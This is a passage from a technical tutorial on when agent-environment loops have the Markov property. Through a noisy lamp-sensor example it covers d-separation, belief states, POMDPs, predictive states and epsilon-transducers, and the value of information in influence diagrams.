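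Another premise is that no arrow skips a step. *Dynamic environments*, a tutorial slide, derives the independence of past and future from the absence of arrows from time $t$ to time $t+2$. Suppose the lamp's button has a delay, so that a press at time $t$ affects the lamp at time $t+2$. The arrow from $A_{t-1}$ to $E_{t+1}$ then links the past to the future without passing through $E_t$ or $M_t$. A lamp that is off will be on at the next step with probability 0.9 if the agent pressed the button one step ago and 0.1 if it didn't. Whether it did can't be determined from memory, which holds the last reading and not the last action.

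If the state includes every variable in the present time slice, it makes the future independent of the past as long as no arrow skips a step. If the state includes only some of those variables, they must also block every path from past to future. The lamp's state alone was not enough because it left such a path open, even though no arrow skips a step.

### Which variables carry the past

A line can divide the variables of any unrolled network into earlier and later ones so that no arrow points from later to earlier. Once the earlier variables with arrows crossing the line are known, the other earlier variables add no information about the later ones. How many variables must be known depends on where the line is drawn. In the lamp example, two are enough if the line falls just before the reading, but if it falls just after the action, all four variables of the slice have arrows crossing it.

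The published versions of the loop arrange their arrows differently, so their full states differ too.

| Version | Variables that carry the past | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | $E_t$ and $M_t$ | the reading and action follow from these two |
| Biehl and colleagues | $E_{t-1}$ and $M_t$ | the action $A_t$ comes between $M_t$ and $E_t$ |
| *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* | $E_t$, $M_t$ and $A_t$ | one random draw produces both action and memory |

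In the version by Biehl and colleagues, $E_t$ and $M_t$ would not form a full state for an agent that acts partly at random, even though their time indices match. The agent forms $M_t$ before it chooses $A_t$, and then stores $A_t$ in its next memory, $M_{t+1}$. Someone who sees a lit lamp can guess whether the agent pressed from whether the lamp was lit before, so the lamp's past helps predict $M_{t+1}$.

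*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* uses all four variables of a slice as its state, which is more than it needs but harmless. Its proof is a version of the second one above. It divides the product up to one step by the product up to the step before, and almost all the factors cancel. The states therefore form a single *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones only through the most recent one. The paper calls it the global Markov chain because it covers both agent and environment.

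For the lamp, the chain has four states. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

| Now: lamp, memory | off, "off" | off, "on" | on, "off" | on, "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, "off" | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| off, "on" | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| on, "off" | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| on, "on" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Aghamov and colleagues note that a network with $k$ two-valued variables in each slice is equivalent to a chain with $2^k$ states, which would be 16 states for the lamp example. Four states are enough here because the reading and the action only pass influence between the lamp and the memory.

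*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* starts with a loop that contains only environment and memory, each of which depends on both at the previous step. It then constructs the sensor and action variables. Two environment states give the same sensor value if they have the same effect on the memory, and two memory states give the same action if they have the same effect on the environment. Adding these variables doesn't change any of the probabilities of environment and memory.

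That construction doesn't reproduce the lamp exactly, because it assumes that the next environment and the next memory are independent given the present ones. In fact, one reading affects both the next memory and, through the action, the next lamp state. From the state "off, 'off'", the lamp comes on with probability 0.74 and the memory holds "off" with probability 0.80. If these were independent, both would happen with probability 0.59, but the table gives 0.72. The lamp and memory together still form a Markov chain, but their next values have to be drawn from a joint distribution.

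### What time-invariance adds

Neither proof requires the tables to be the same at every step. If the lamp's sensor becomes less accurate on a known schedule, the rows of the transition table change from step to step, but $E_t$ and $M_t$ still screen off the past. This differs from the sensor that might be broken, because the observer already knows the schedule and can learn nothing more about it from the past. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* likewise uses only the placement of the arrows to prove that time slices form a Markov chain, and it defines time-homogeneity separately.

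If the template is also time-invariant, the same variables hold all the relevant information about the past at every step, and one transition table covers every step. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) uses a property of this kind to distinguish laws from brute facts. Suppose a state at time 5 leads to a certain state at time 8 in half of all cases. This is a brute fact if it holds only for those times, but a law if it holds for every time $t$ and time $t+3$. More generally, it is a law if every symmetry of the system preserves it. On this account, the lamp's transition table is a candidate for a law, while the equal chance that the lamp starts on or off is a fact about time 0.

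### Enlarging the state

If arrows skip steps, the modeller can add the missing variables to the state. For the button with the delay, adding the last action $A_{t-1}$ is enough, and it doubles the number of states from four to eight. In general, if no arrow spans more than $k$ steps, a state that holds the last $k$ slices includes the starting variable of every arrow that crosses the line.

Van Kampen's example is a walker on a line who tends to keep going in the same direction. The walker's current position alone doesn't determine the probabilities of the next step, because it leaves out the direction of travel, but the last two positions do. He concludes that whether a physical process is Markovian depends on the variables used to describe it.

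Knowing a fixed number of past steps isn't always enough to make the earlier ones irrelevant. Van Kampen mentions long polymer molecules, which physicists often model as random walks that can't revisit a position, so every earlier position matters. A persistent hidden cause creates the same difficulty. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020), which develops a test for the Markov property, uses d-separation to show that when the environment's state is hidden, no number of past measurements is generally enough to restore that property.

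A state may also include the whole past. Every process then has the Markov property, because the state omits nothing from the past that could improve a prediction. The property therefore seems to be a trivial result of how the state is defined, one that no experiment could refute.

The objection is correct if the state can be anything, but it doesn't apply to the claim that a particular set of variables is enough. That claim can be false, as it was for the lamp's state without the memory, and it is more useful the smaller the set is. The lamp's full state has four possible values, while a record of the lamp and the sensor over ten steps has about a million. Each of the four states occurs many times in a run of a few thousand steps, so an investigator can estimate every row of the table. A state that contains the whole history never occurs twice in one run, so an investigator can't estimate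 its transition probabilities from that run.

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a limited number of preceding ones, show how many states a model can have. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model with $n$ possible tokens and a window of $k$ tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with roughly $n^k$ states. With 50,000 tokens and a window of only ten, that is about $10^{47}$. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that far fewer states matter, because most strings of tokens are not language. If only $b$ tokens can sensibly follow any given one, the number falls to about $n b^{k-1}$. With $b = 100$, this is $5 \times 10^{22}$, which is still far too many to list in a table. The equivalence to a Markov chain is exact, however, and may help to prove theorems about such models.

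Modellers would like the smallest state that, once known, makes the future independent of the past. *Representations and Classifications of Stochastic Processes* shows how to construct minimal Markov representations of processes in discrete time, and finds that some processes have more than one, so the process alone doesn't always determine its state.

A modeller can sometimes leave out a variable and lose very little. For example, physicists successfully treat the position of a particle suspended in a liquid as its full state, even though the particle also has a velocity. Van Kampen explains that when friction is strong, collisions are so frequent that the velocity quickly settles into a distribution that no longer depends on its earlier values. The particle's past then has almost no influence on its future beyond its effect on the current position.

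### What the Markov property is not

A Markov process can contain an agent with a memory, even though people often describe such processes as having no memory. The lamp's loop is a Markov chain because what its agent remembers is part of the present state. The loop would still be a Markov chain if the agent stored every reading since the beginning. If the agent had no memory, the lamp's state would be the full state by itself.

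The Markov property means that the past has no influence on the future beyond what the present already contains. Forgetting, in which the present loses its influence on the distant future, is a separate property. The lamp in the loop has both. If the memory holds "on", the lamp will be on at the next step with probability 0.10 if it is off now and 0.90 if it is on now. Four steps from now, those probabilities are 0.74 and 0.77. A lamp that nobody touches and that never fails is also a Markov chain, but it keeps its first state forever.

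A process can also be stationary without being Markovian. In the long run, the lamp's states, taken without the agent's memory, form a stationary sequence. This sequence is not Markovian because, when the lamp is off, the probability that it will be on at the next step is 0.53 if it was also off one step earlier and 0.38 if it was on. Conversely, the lamp and memory together are Markovian from time 0, long before their probabilities stop changing.

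Knowing the full state also doesn't make the future certain, since the lamp and its sensor still behave randomly. A system that follows exact laws can lack the Markov property if an observer describes it by the wrong variables. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sees its current camera image but not its velocity. The same action can have different outcomes after two identical images if the robot was moving at different speeds. Recent images would help, since they show how fast the scene is changing.

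### The same independence backwards

Conditional independence is symmetric, so if the past doesn't help predict the future once the present is known, the future doesn't help infer the past either. For example, if someone knows $E_1$ and $M_1$ and wants to work out whether the lamp was on at time 0, seeing what happens at time 2 won't help.

The arrows still point forward in time, so switching the lamp by hand at time 1 changes the probabilities for time 2 but not for time 0. The forward probabilities are the same at every step, but the backward ones also depend on how common each state was, so they can change until the process becomes stationary. Suppose the lamp is on and the memory holds "off". At time 1, the probability that the lamp was off one step earlier is 0.97, because the agent started with "off" in memory and most likely saw a dark lamp and pressed. In the long run, that probability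 is only 0.50, because the lamp is usually on and the "off" in memory is often a misreading.

Knowing the present can also make parts of the past dependent on one another. In an endless loop, infinitely many paths connect two past variables through the future. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* points out that each of these paths must contain a collider, since the arrows point forward in time and the path has to turn back somewhere. Knowing the present state can open these paths, because that state consists of such colliders.

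Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin to decide whether to press the button at time 0, so that the press is independent of whether the lamp was on. At time 1, the lamp is on and the agent's memory holds "off". Given only this, the probability that the button was pressed is 0.74. If the lamp was off at time 0, the probability rises to 0.90, since something must have switched it on. If the lamp was already on, it falls to 0.10. Learning whether the button was pressed or whether the lamp was on at time 0 doesn't further help predict time 2, but each is now strong evidence about the other.

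## When part of the state is hidden

An observer can ignore the past when predicting the future only if they know the full current state. The agent in the lamp example never does, because it sees the lamp through a sensor that is wrong one time in five. An observer who has only the sensor readings can improve a prediction by using earlier readings, however many they already have.

### Leaving out the lamp brings the past back

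Suppose nobody presses the button, so the lamp keeps its state with probability 0.9 at every step. The graph is then a chain of lamp states, $E_0 \to E_1 \to E_2$ and so on, with an arrow from each state to its reading. If an observer sees only the readings, this is a *hidden Markov model*, a Markov chain whose states are hidden and whose visible outputs depend on the current state.

The table gives the probability that the third reading, $S_2$, is "on".

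| Known about time 1 | If the first reading was "on" | If the first reading was "off" |
|---|---|---|
| second reading "on" | 0.701 | 0.540 |
| lamp on | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| lamp off | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Knowing the lamp's true state at time 1, $E_1$, makes the first reading, $S_0$, irrelevant to predicting the third, $S_2$, because $E_1$ blocks the only path between them, $S_0 \leftarrow E_0 \to E_1 \to E_2 \to S_2$. The second reading, $S_1$, is not on that path. It is evidence about $E_1$ but may be wrong, so the first reading is still useful as a check on it. For example, an "on" that follows an "off" is more likely to be a sensor error than an "on" that follows another "on".

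The lamp states form a chain, and each reading depends directly only on the lamp's state at that time, so no set of readings blocks the path between two others. A Bayesian network over the readings alone would therefore need an arrow between every pair. Ten readings would need 45 arrows, compared with 19 in the graph that includes the lamp states.

Old readings do become less useful. The table below shows how much the first reading still changes the probability that the next reading is "on", after various readings in between.

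| Readings in between | If the first was "on" | If the first was "off" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.701 | 0.540 | 0.161 |
| on, on | 0.717 | 0.663 | 0.054 |
| on, on, on, on | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.004 |
| on, off | 0.528 | 0.379 | 0.150 |
| on, off, on, off | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.082 |

The influence of the first reading fades quickly if the later readings agree with one another. If they conflict, the observer remains unsure about the lamp, and the first reading's influence lasts longer.

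The influence of the first reading never fades completely. Let $b$ be the probability that the lamp is on, given the readings so far. The probability that it is on at the next step is $0.1 + 0.8b$, which is higher when $b$ is higher. If two observers then see the same reading, the one who gave "on" the higher probability beforehand still does so afterwards. Two observers who disagree only because they saw different first readings will therefore still disagree after any number of shared readings. There are exceptions, such as a sensor that is always right, where the latest reading is enough. But in general, no fixed number of past readings can replace the hidden state.

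### The belief state

The number $b$ specifies the observer's *belief state*, the probability of each possible hidden state of the environment given everything observed and done so far. If the environment has more than two states, the belief state is a list with one probability for each.

Belief states are most useful for choosing actions. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is an early paper on choosing actions when part of the state is hidden. The standard model is now the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has states, actions and observations, a table for the next state given the current state and action, a table for the observations, and a reward for each action in each state. Adding a reward, such as one point for each step when the lamp is on, makes the lamp and its sensor a POMDP.

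*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot that moves around an office building and sometimes mistakes one kind of junction for another. If it reacts only to its latest observation, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Remembering only its most probable location isn't enough either, because a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess. The paper therefore gives the robot a belief state, which records how uncertain it is as well as where it probably is.

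To derive the update rule for the lamp, let $h_t$ be the history up to time $t$, meaning the readings $s_0, \ldots, s_t$ and the actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}$. The belief state is $b_t(e) = P(E_t = e \mid h_t)$. The first step predicts the next lamp state from the action:

$$\bar{b}_{t+1}(e') = \sum_{e} P(e' \mid e, a_t)\, b_t(e)$$

This step relies on two independences. By the Markov condition, the next lamp state is independent of the history given the current lamp state and the action. The current lamp state $E_t$ is also independent of the action $A_t$ given the history. Any path between them through the past is blocked at a known reading or a known earlier action, because the path leaves that node along an outgoing arrow. Any path through the future is blocked at an unknown collider. The second independence fails if whoever presses the button can see the lamp.

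The second step uses Bayes' rule to take account of the new reading:

$$b_{t+1}(e') = \frac{P(s_{t+1} \mid e')\, \bar{b}_{t+1}(e')}{\sum_{e''} P(s_{t+1} \mid e'')\, \bar{b}_{t+1}(e'')}$$

The denominator is the probability of the new reading, and it makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

Suppose the first reading is "on" and nobody presses the button. The lamp is on at time 0 with probability 0.80. The prediction for time 1 is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second reading is also "on", the belief rises to

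$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.74}{0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26} = \frac{0.592}{0.644} = 0.919$$

The prediction for time 2 is then 0.835, and the third reading is "on" with probability 0.8 × 0.835 + 0.2 × 0.165 = 0.701, as in the first table. If the first reading is "off", the same steps give 0.20 after that reading, 0.26 as the prediction for time 1, 0.584 after the second reading, and a probability of 0.540 that the third reading is "on".

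An observation can be informative even when nothing seems to have happened. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. An attempt to move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, except that an agent that would hit the end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts in one of the three ordinary squares with equal probability. It tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time.

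| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| after one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| after two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent would probably have reached the goal by now if it had started in square 1 or 2, so it is most likely in square 4.

### Why the belief state can replace the history

To predict future readings, an observer who knows the belief state doesn't need the rest of the history. To prove this, fix the actions $a_t, \ldots, a_{T-1}$ in advance, as if someone set the button from outside. The future readings then have the probability

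$$P(s_{t+1:T} \mid h_t, do(a_{t:T-1})) = \sum_{e_t} b_t(e_t) \sum_{e_{t+1:T}} \prod_{k=t}^{T-1} P(e_{k+1} \mid e_k, a_k)\, P(s_{k+1} \mid e_{k+1})$$

Once the actions are fixed, the lamp's future is independent of its past given its current state. The product therefore has no term for the history, which enters the right-hand side only through $b_t$. If two histories lead to the same belief state, every sequence of future readings has the same probability after either one, for every plan of action.

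In the lamp example, one such pair of histories is ("off", press, "on") and ("on", leave, "on"). After the first reading, the probability that the lamp is on is 0.20 in the first history and 0.80 in the second. Pressing the button raises 0.20 to 0.74, and leaving it alone lowers 0.80 to 0.74. The final "on" reading raises both to 0.919. Someone who has only this number can't tell which history produced it, but can predict the lamp as well as someone who knows the history.

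The belief state also forms a Markov chain when each action depends only on the current belief. This is because the current belief and the action determine the probability of each reading, and together with the reading they determine the next belief. *Incomplete Information in Markovian Decision Models* (Rhenius, 1974) gives a method for converting partially observed models into fully observed ones that keep the Markov property, for fairly general sets of states.

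This conversion replaces a small hidden state space with a large visible one. The lamp has two states, but a belief about it can be any number between 0 and 1. With more than two states, the possible beliefs form a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex, which *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* uses as the state space of the control problem.

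Planning over infinitely many beliefs is still possible because the best achievable reward has a simple form. Suppose an agent has one action left and wants the lamp to be on afterwards. Leaving the button alone succeeds with probability $0.1 + 0.8b$, and pressing it succeeds with probability $0.9 - 0.8b$. Both are straight lines in $b$, and the best achievable probability of success is the higher of the two. It is lowest at $b = 0.5$, where the agent knows least. With more steps left there are more possible plans, but each still gives a straight line. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* proves that the optimal reward is always piecewise linear and convex in the belief, and uses this property to calculate the best policy.

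The proof fixed the actions in advance because the lamp agent's choices also depend on its memory, which the belief about the lamp doesn't include.

### An unknown probability is a hidden cause that never changes

The update rule works only if the observer knows the probability tables. The observer doesn't know them for the earlier sensor that was equally likely to be sound (accuracy 0.8) or broken (accuracy 0.5). The sensor's condition, $\Theta$, is a hidden variable with an arrow to every reading, so it is a common cause of all the readings.

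The same update rule works if the hidden state includes $\Theta$ as well as the lamp, which gives four combinations to track. After a first "on", the lamp is on with probability 0.65, but the probability that the sensor is sound stays at 0.5, because both kinds of sensor are equally likely to give that reading. The lamp rarely changes if the button stays untouched, so readings that agree are evidence of a sound sensor. The probability that the sensor is sound rises to 0.56 if the second reading is also "on" and falls to 0.42 if it is "off".

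Evidence about the lamp fades because the lamp changes, but evidence about $\Theta$ doesn't fade. The easiest case to calculate is an observer who can see the lamp and check each reading against it. If $k$ out of $n$ readings were correct, the odds that the sensor is sound are

$$1.6^{k} \times 0.4^{\,n-k}$$

Each correct reading multiplies the odds that the sensor is sound by 0.8/0.5, and each error multiplies them by 0.2/0.5. The probability that the sensor is sound is 0.87 after eight correct readings out of ten, and 0.63 after seven. The order of the correct and incorrect readings doesn't affect these probabilities.

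A learner's whole past therefore stays relevant, but the learner may not need to store all of it, since two counts are enough here.

Biehl and colleagues use the same structure for their learning agent, with hidden parameters $\theta$ for all the probabilities it doesn't know. The data are the readings and actions before time $t$, and the future consists of the readings and environment states from $t$ on. The agent's predictions then split into two factors:

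$$P(\text{future}, e_{0:t-1}, \theta \mid \text{plan}, \text{data}) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{plan}, e_{t-1}, \theta)\; P(e_{0:t-1}, \theta \mid \text{data})$$

The first factor comes directly from the model, so the data affect the prediction only through the second factor, which contains the probabilities of the past states and the parameters. If the agent knew the last environment state $e_{t-1}$ but not $\theta$, the data would still affect the prediction.

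Storage for the data grows in proportion to time, but Biehl and colleagues note that the number of operations for exact inference in this setting grows exponentially. They therefore also describe an approximate method, which searches a simpler family of distributions for one close to the exact answer.

### Grouping histories by what they predict

A belief state is a probability distribution over hidden states, so it requires a list of what those states might be. Someone who has only records of readings and actions can define states without such a list, by putting two histories in the same class if they give the same predictions:

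$$h_t \sim h'_t \quad \text{if} \quad P(s_{t+1:T} \mid h_t, do(a_{t:T-1})) = P(s_{t+1:T} \mid h'_t, do(a_{t:T-1}))$$

This must hold for every sequence of future readings and actions, of any length. Each class of histories is a *predictive state*. Researchers in computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and use information, call it a causal state, though it need not cause anything.

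The histories ("off", press, "on") and ("on", leave, "on") belong to the same predictive state because they lead to the same belief. Different beliefs can also belong to the same predictive state. Suppose the sensor is known to be broken, so its readings are random, and the lamp starts on with probability 0.6. The belief becomes 0.58 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.42 if it presses. In either case, every future reading is "on" with probability 0.5, so all beliefs about the lamp belong to the same predictive state.

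With the usual sensor, different beliefs about the lamp always predict different readings, so each possible belief is a separate predictive state. Even a run of "on" readings with the button untouched produces infinitely many beliefs: 0.80, 0.919, 0.953, 0.962 and so on, approaching about 0.964 without reaching it.

### The smallest model and the smallest predictive model

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how far one can simplify a simulated environment without an agent inside it being able to detect the difference. They are interested in testing AI agents in simulations before deployment. An agent interacts with its environment only through its actions and observations, so it cannot distinguish between two models that give the same probabilities of observations for every sequence of actions.

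A model that uses the full history as its state is always suitable, because the history contains everything that could affect the next observation except the next action. But such a model is very inefficient. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who can't forget anything.

Merging histories that lead to the same predictions gives a smaller model called the *epsilon-transducer*. A transducer takes actions as inputs, produces observations as outputs and keeps an internal state. The epsilon-transducer's states are the predictive states, and the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state.

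A model is *predictive* if its state contains no information about future observations beyond what the history provides. The epsilon-transducer is the smallest such model. This is easiest to see when the state is calculated from the history. Two histories that give different predictions must then lead to different states, or at least one of the predictions would be wrong, so the state needs at least as many values as there are predictive states. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging all the equivalent states of any predictive model produces the epsilon-transducer.

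A model that isn't predictive can be much smaller. The original model of the lamp has only two states, on and off, while its epsilon-transducer has infinitely many. One state wouldn't be enough, because it would wrongly make the readings independent of one another. A computer can run the two-state simulation easily, but an agent inside it can't know which state the lamp is in. The epsilon-transducer describes what the agent could work out from its observations.

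In other cases, the predictive model is the smaller one. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot that has a deck of 13 cards and can see only the colour of the top one. It can move that card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. A simulation that tracks every card needs 13! states, about 6.2 billion. They say the robot needs to track only the numbers of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states.

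These counts are enough to predict the next unseen card, but not the whole future. After 13 moves without a shuffle, the first card returns to the top, and from then on the order of the colours matters. "Red, black" and "black, red" are therefore different predictive states, although their counts are the same. There are $2^k$ possible colour sequences of length $k$, for $k$ from 0 to 13, so a model that also records the order needs fewer than 16,384 states, still a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion.

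Sometimes a state duplicates no other, but its predictions are a weighted sum of the predictions of other states. Merging can't remove it. Rosas and colleagues show that a *generalised transducer* can, because it allows negative numbers where an ordinary model has probabilities. The probabilities of observations are still correct, and this method always reaches the minimum number of states for this wider class of models. But nobody can simulate a state that occurs with probability −0.2, or say what it would mean for the environment to be in that state. The most compact model may therefore be impossible to interpret, so Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose.

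Another possible purpose is to trace an unwanted outcome back to its origin. A *retrodictive belief* gives the probabilities of an earlier state in light of what happened later. For example, after a first reading of "on", the probability that the lamp was on at time 0 is 0.80. If the next reading is "off" and nobody pressed the button, that probability falls to 0.584.

Rosas and colleagues also ask when a model can run backwards one step at a time. It can if the earlier state is independent of all other actions, given the next state and the action between the two. The lamp meets this condition if its probability of being on at the start is 0.5, because that probability then stays at 0.5 for any sequence of presses chosen in advance. If the starting probability is 0.6, the probability at time 1 is 0.58 after leaving the button alone and 0.42 after pressing it. Someone inferring the state at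 time 1 from the state at time 2 would then need to know the first action as well as the second.

### Predicting the environment, the agent or both

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same grouping to three prediction problems. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions, and an agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts both as the agent and environment run together, with neither the actions nor the observations chosen from outside.

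How the histories are grouped depends on the question. In the lamp example, the environment model needs the belief about the lamp, while the agent model needs only the agent's memory, which has two values. The joint model needs both.

Their main example has an environment with a hidden state of 0 or 1. An agent can *reset* the state, which replaces it with a fair coin toss, or *hold* it, which leaves it unchanged. A sensor then reads the new state and is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, set here at 0.2. The agent follows a simple rule:

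1. Reset the state.
2. Hold it once.
3. If the reading after that hold is 1, hold it once more. Otherwise skip this step.
4. Start again with a reset.

The unrestricted environment model must cover every sequence of actions, including endless holds. While the state stays fixed, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the state is 1 by four, and each reading of 0 divides them by four. The odds can become arbitrarily high or low, and each value gives a different probability for the next reading after a hold. The model therefore has infinitely many states.

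The joint model has only five states, because the agent never holds more than twice in a row.

| Joint state | Next action | Probability that the hidden state is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about to reset | reset | irrelevant | 0.50 |
| reset, then read 1 | hold | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| reset, then read 0 | hold | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| read 1 twice | hold | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| read 0, then 1 | hold | 0.50 | 0.50 |

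The last state differs from the first in its next action, although both give the same probability for the next reading.

Baltieri and colleagues also define a *restricted* environment model, which predicts observations only for actions that the agent might take. Given any other action, the model returns a failure symbol and moves to a "sink" state, where it returns the same symbol forever.

| Model | Number of states |
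|---|---|
| Environment, any actions | infinite |
| Agent, any observations | 3 |
| Agent and environment together | 5 |
| Environment, only actions the agent might take | 6, including the sink |
| Agent, only observations that might occur | 4, including the sink |

The restricted agent model has a sink, but no question about the agent leads to it here, because the sensor can make an error at any step and so every sequence of readings is possible.

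The restricted environment model has at most one more state than the joint model. If two histories are in the same joint state, each pair of action and observation has the same probability after both. When the action's probability is above zero, dividing by that probability gives the probability of the observation given the action, which is therefore also the same for both histories. The joint model thus determines the whole restricted model, and the sink accounts for the possible extra state.

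This argument fails for actions that the agent never takes, because it would require dividing by zero. All the histories after which the agent is about to reset form one joint state, although the probability that the hidden state is 1 ranges from 0.06 to 0.98 across them. The difference doesn't matter if the agent resets. But if someone made it hold instead, the next reading would be 1 with probability 0.24 after some of these histories and 0.79 after others. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact representation learned from an agent's runs may similarly describe only the coupled process, not how the environment would respond to other actions.

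The restriction doesn't always produce a finite model. It does in their example because regular resets make the old evidence irrelevant. The lamp agent has no reset, and it leaves the button alone for as long as the sensor keeps reading "on". These "on" readings alone can produce infinitely many beliefs, each with a different prediction for the next reading. Both the joint model and the restricted environment model for the lamp therefore have infinitely many states, although the agent's behaviour requires only two.

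## What an agent has to remember

An agent needs to remember different things to act well than to predict well. For acting, a past observation is worth keeping only if it can improve a later decision, and the graph can show that many observations cannot.

### The value of an observation

An *influence diagram* is a Bayesian network with decision and utility variables added. The agent makes the decisions, and the utilities measure how good the outcome is. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. According to *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013), Howard and Matheson introduced these diagrams in 1981 to model the problems of a single decision maker.

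Suppose the lamp agent acts only once, at time 0. The utility $U$ is 1 if the lamp is on at time 1 and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility is the probability that the lamp is on.

| What the agent sees before acting | Best rule | Lamp on at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | either action | 0.50 |
| the reading $S_0$ | press after "off" | 0.74 |
| the lamp's state $E_0$ | press if the lamp is off | 0.90 |
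| both | press if the lamp is off | 0.90 |

The *value of information* of an observation is the best expected utility with it minus the best expected utility without it. The reading is worth 0.24 to an agent that would otherwise see nothing and 0 to an agent that can see the lamp.

The graph alone implies the second result. An observation $X$ can help with a decision $D$ only if $X$ is not d-separated from the utility that $D$ affects, given $D$ and everything else the agent knows when it decides. In the lamp example, conditioning on the known state $E_0$ blocks the path $S_0 \leftarrow E_0 \to E_1 \to U$, and conditioning on the action $A_0$ blocks $S_0 \to A_0 \to E_1 \to U$. The action counts as known because the agent holds each option fixed while evaluating it.

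To see why the test works for a single decision, let $W$ be the agent's other observations. If $X$ is independent of $U$ given $D$ and $W$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, w, x] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, w]$$

for every option $d$. The option with the highest expected utility is then the same for every value of $X$, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring $X$. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) also uses d-separation to rank some observations by value, but warns that an observation's distance from the utility in the graph is not a reliable guide.

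With several decisions, a useless observation can look useful because a later decision also responds to it. Nilsson and Lauritzen therefore proposed in 2000 deleting the arrows that fail the test one by one and repeating the test after each deletion. The final graph doesn't depend on the order of deletion. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved that this procedure finds every useless observation that can be identified from the graph alone. If the arrow from a chance variable survives, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes observing that variable valuable. In their simplest example, $X$ is a fair coin and the agent earns 1 for matching it. Seeing the coin raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

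The theorem requires that the agent can choose its best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything meets this condition. The lamp agent does not, because what a remembered "off" implies about the lamp's current state depends on how the agent responded to it.

The theorem also excludes an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Such a memory can pass the graphical test and still be worthless, because the agent could have fixed the earlier decision in advance and would then know it without the memory.

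### Who needs a memory

Now suppose the agent acts at every step and earns one point whenever the lamp is on. It sees the lamp's true state and remembers all earlier states and actions. At its last decision, every path from the past to the remaining utility passes through the lamp's present state, which the agent knows, or through the action. The test therefore removes all the arrows from memory into that decision.

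The same argument now applies to the decision before it, because the arrows that let the past affect a utility through the agent's later use of its memory are gone. The argument can be repeated back to the first decision, so an agent that sees the full environment state needs no memory to act optimally. For the lamp, the best rule is to press whenever it is off, which keeps it on with probability 0.9.

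This argument requires each utility to depend only on the current state and action, or on the state that follows. If the agent earned a point whenever the lamp was in the same state as two steps earlier, an arrow would run directly from that earlier state to the utility, and the agent would need to remember that state.

Rosas and colleagues give a condition for full observability that uses only actions and observations. The latest observation can serve as the full state exactly when earlier observations and actions don't improve a prediction of the next observation made from the latest observation and the current action. The lamp's sensor doesn't meet this condition, because an older reading still changes the probability of the next reading.

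With a noisy sensor, the path $S_0 \leftarrow E_0 \to E_1 \to E_2 \to U$ stays open, so the graph allows old readings to be valuable, but whether they are depends on the model's parameters. Suppose nobody presses the button before the agent's one decision.

| Readings so far | Lamp is on | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| on, on | 0.92 | leave |
| off, on | 0.58 | leave |
| on, on, off | 0.56 | leave |
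| off, on, off | 0.25 | press |

If the agent decides after two readings, the first is informative but has no value, because the best action is the same whatever the first reading was, but if it decides after three, the first reading can change the best action. The agent turns the lamp on or keeps it on with probability 0.740 if it uses only the latest reading, and with probability 0.758 if it uses all three.

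When the agent acts at every step, remembering just one earlier reading helps. The best rule without memory is to press after every "off", which keeps the lamp on 74% of the time. The lamp agent's rule, which waits for two "off" readings in a row, keeps it on 76% of the time in the long run. The agent's presses keep the lamp on most of the time, so when a single "off" follows an "on", there is a 0.57 probability that the lamp is still on and the sensor is wrong.

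The belief state is always enough to choose the best action, but it may contain more than the agent needs. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exact beliefs usually take too much computation, so learning agents summarise their history in a vector instead. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) interprets such a vector as the part of the belief that the best action depends on. For the lamp, the immediate choice depends only on whether the belief is above or below 0.5. But the agent can't store just that bit without loss, because "on, on" and "off, on" require the same action now but different actions if the next reading is "off".

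### The predictive gap

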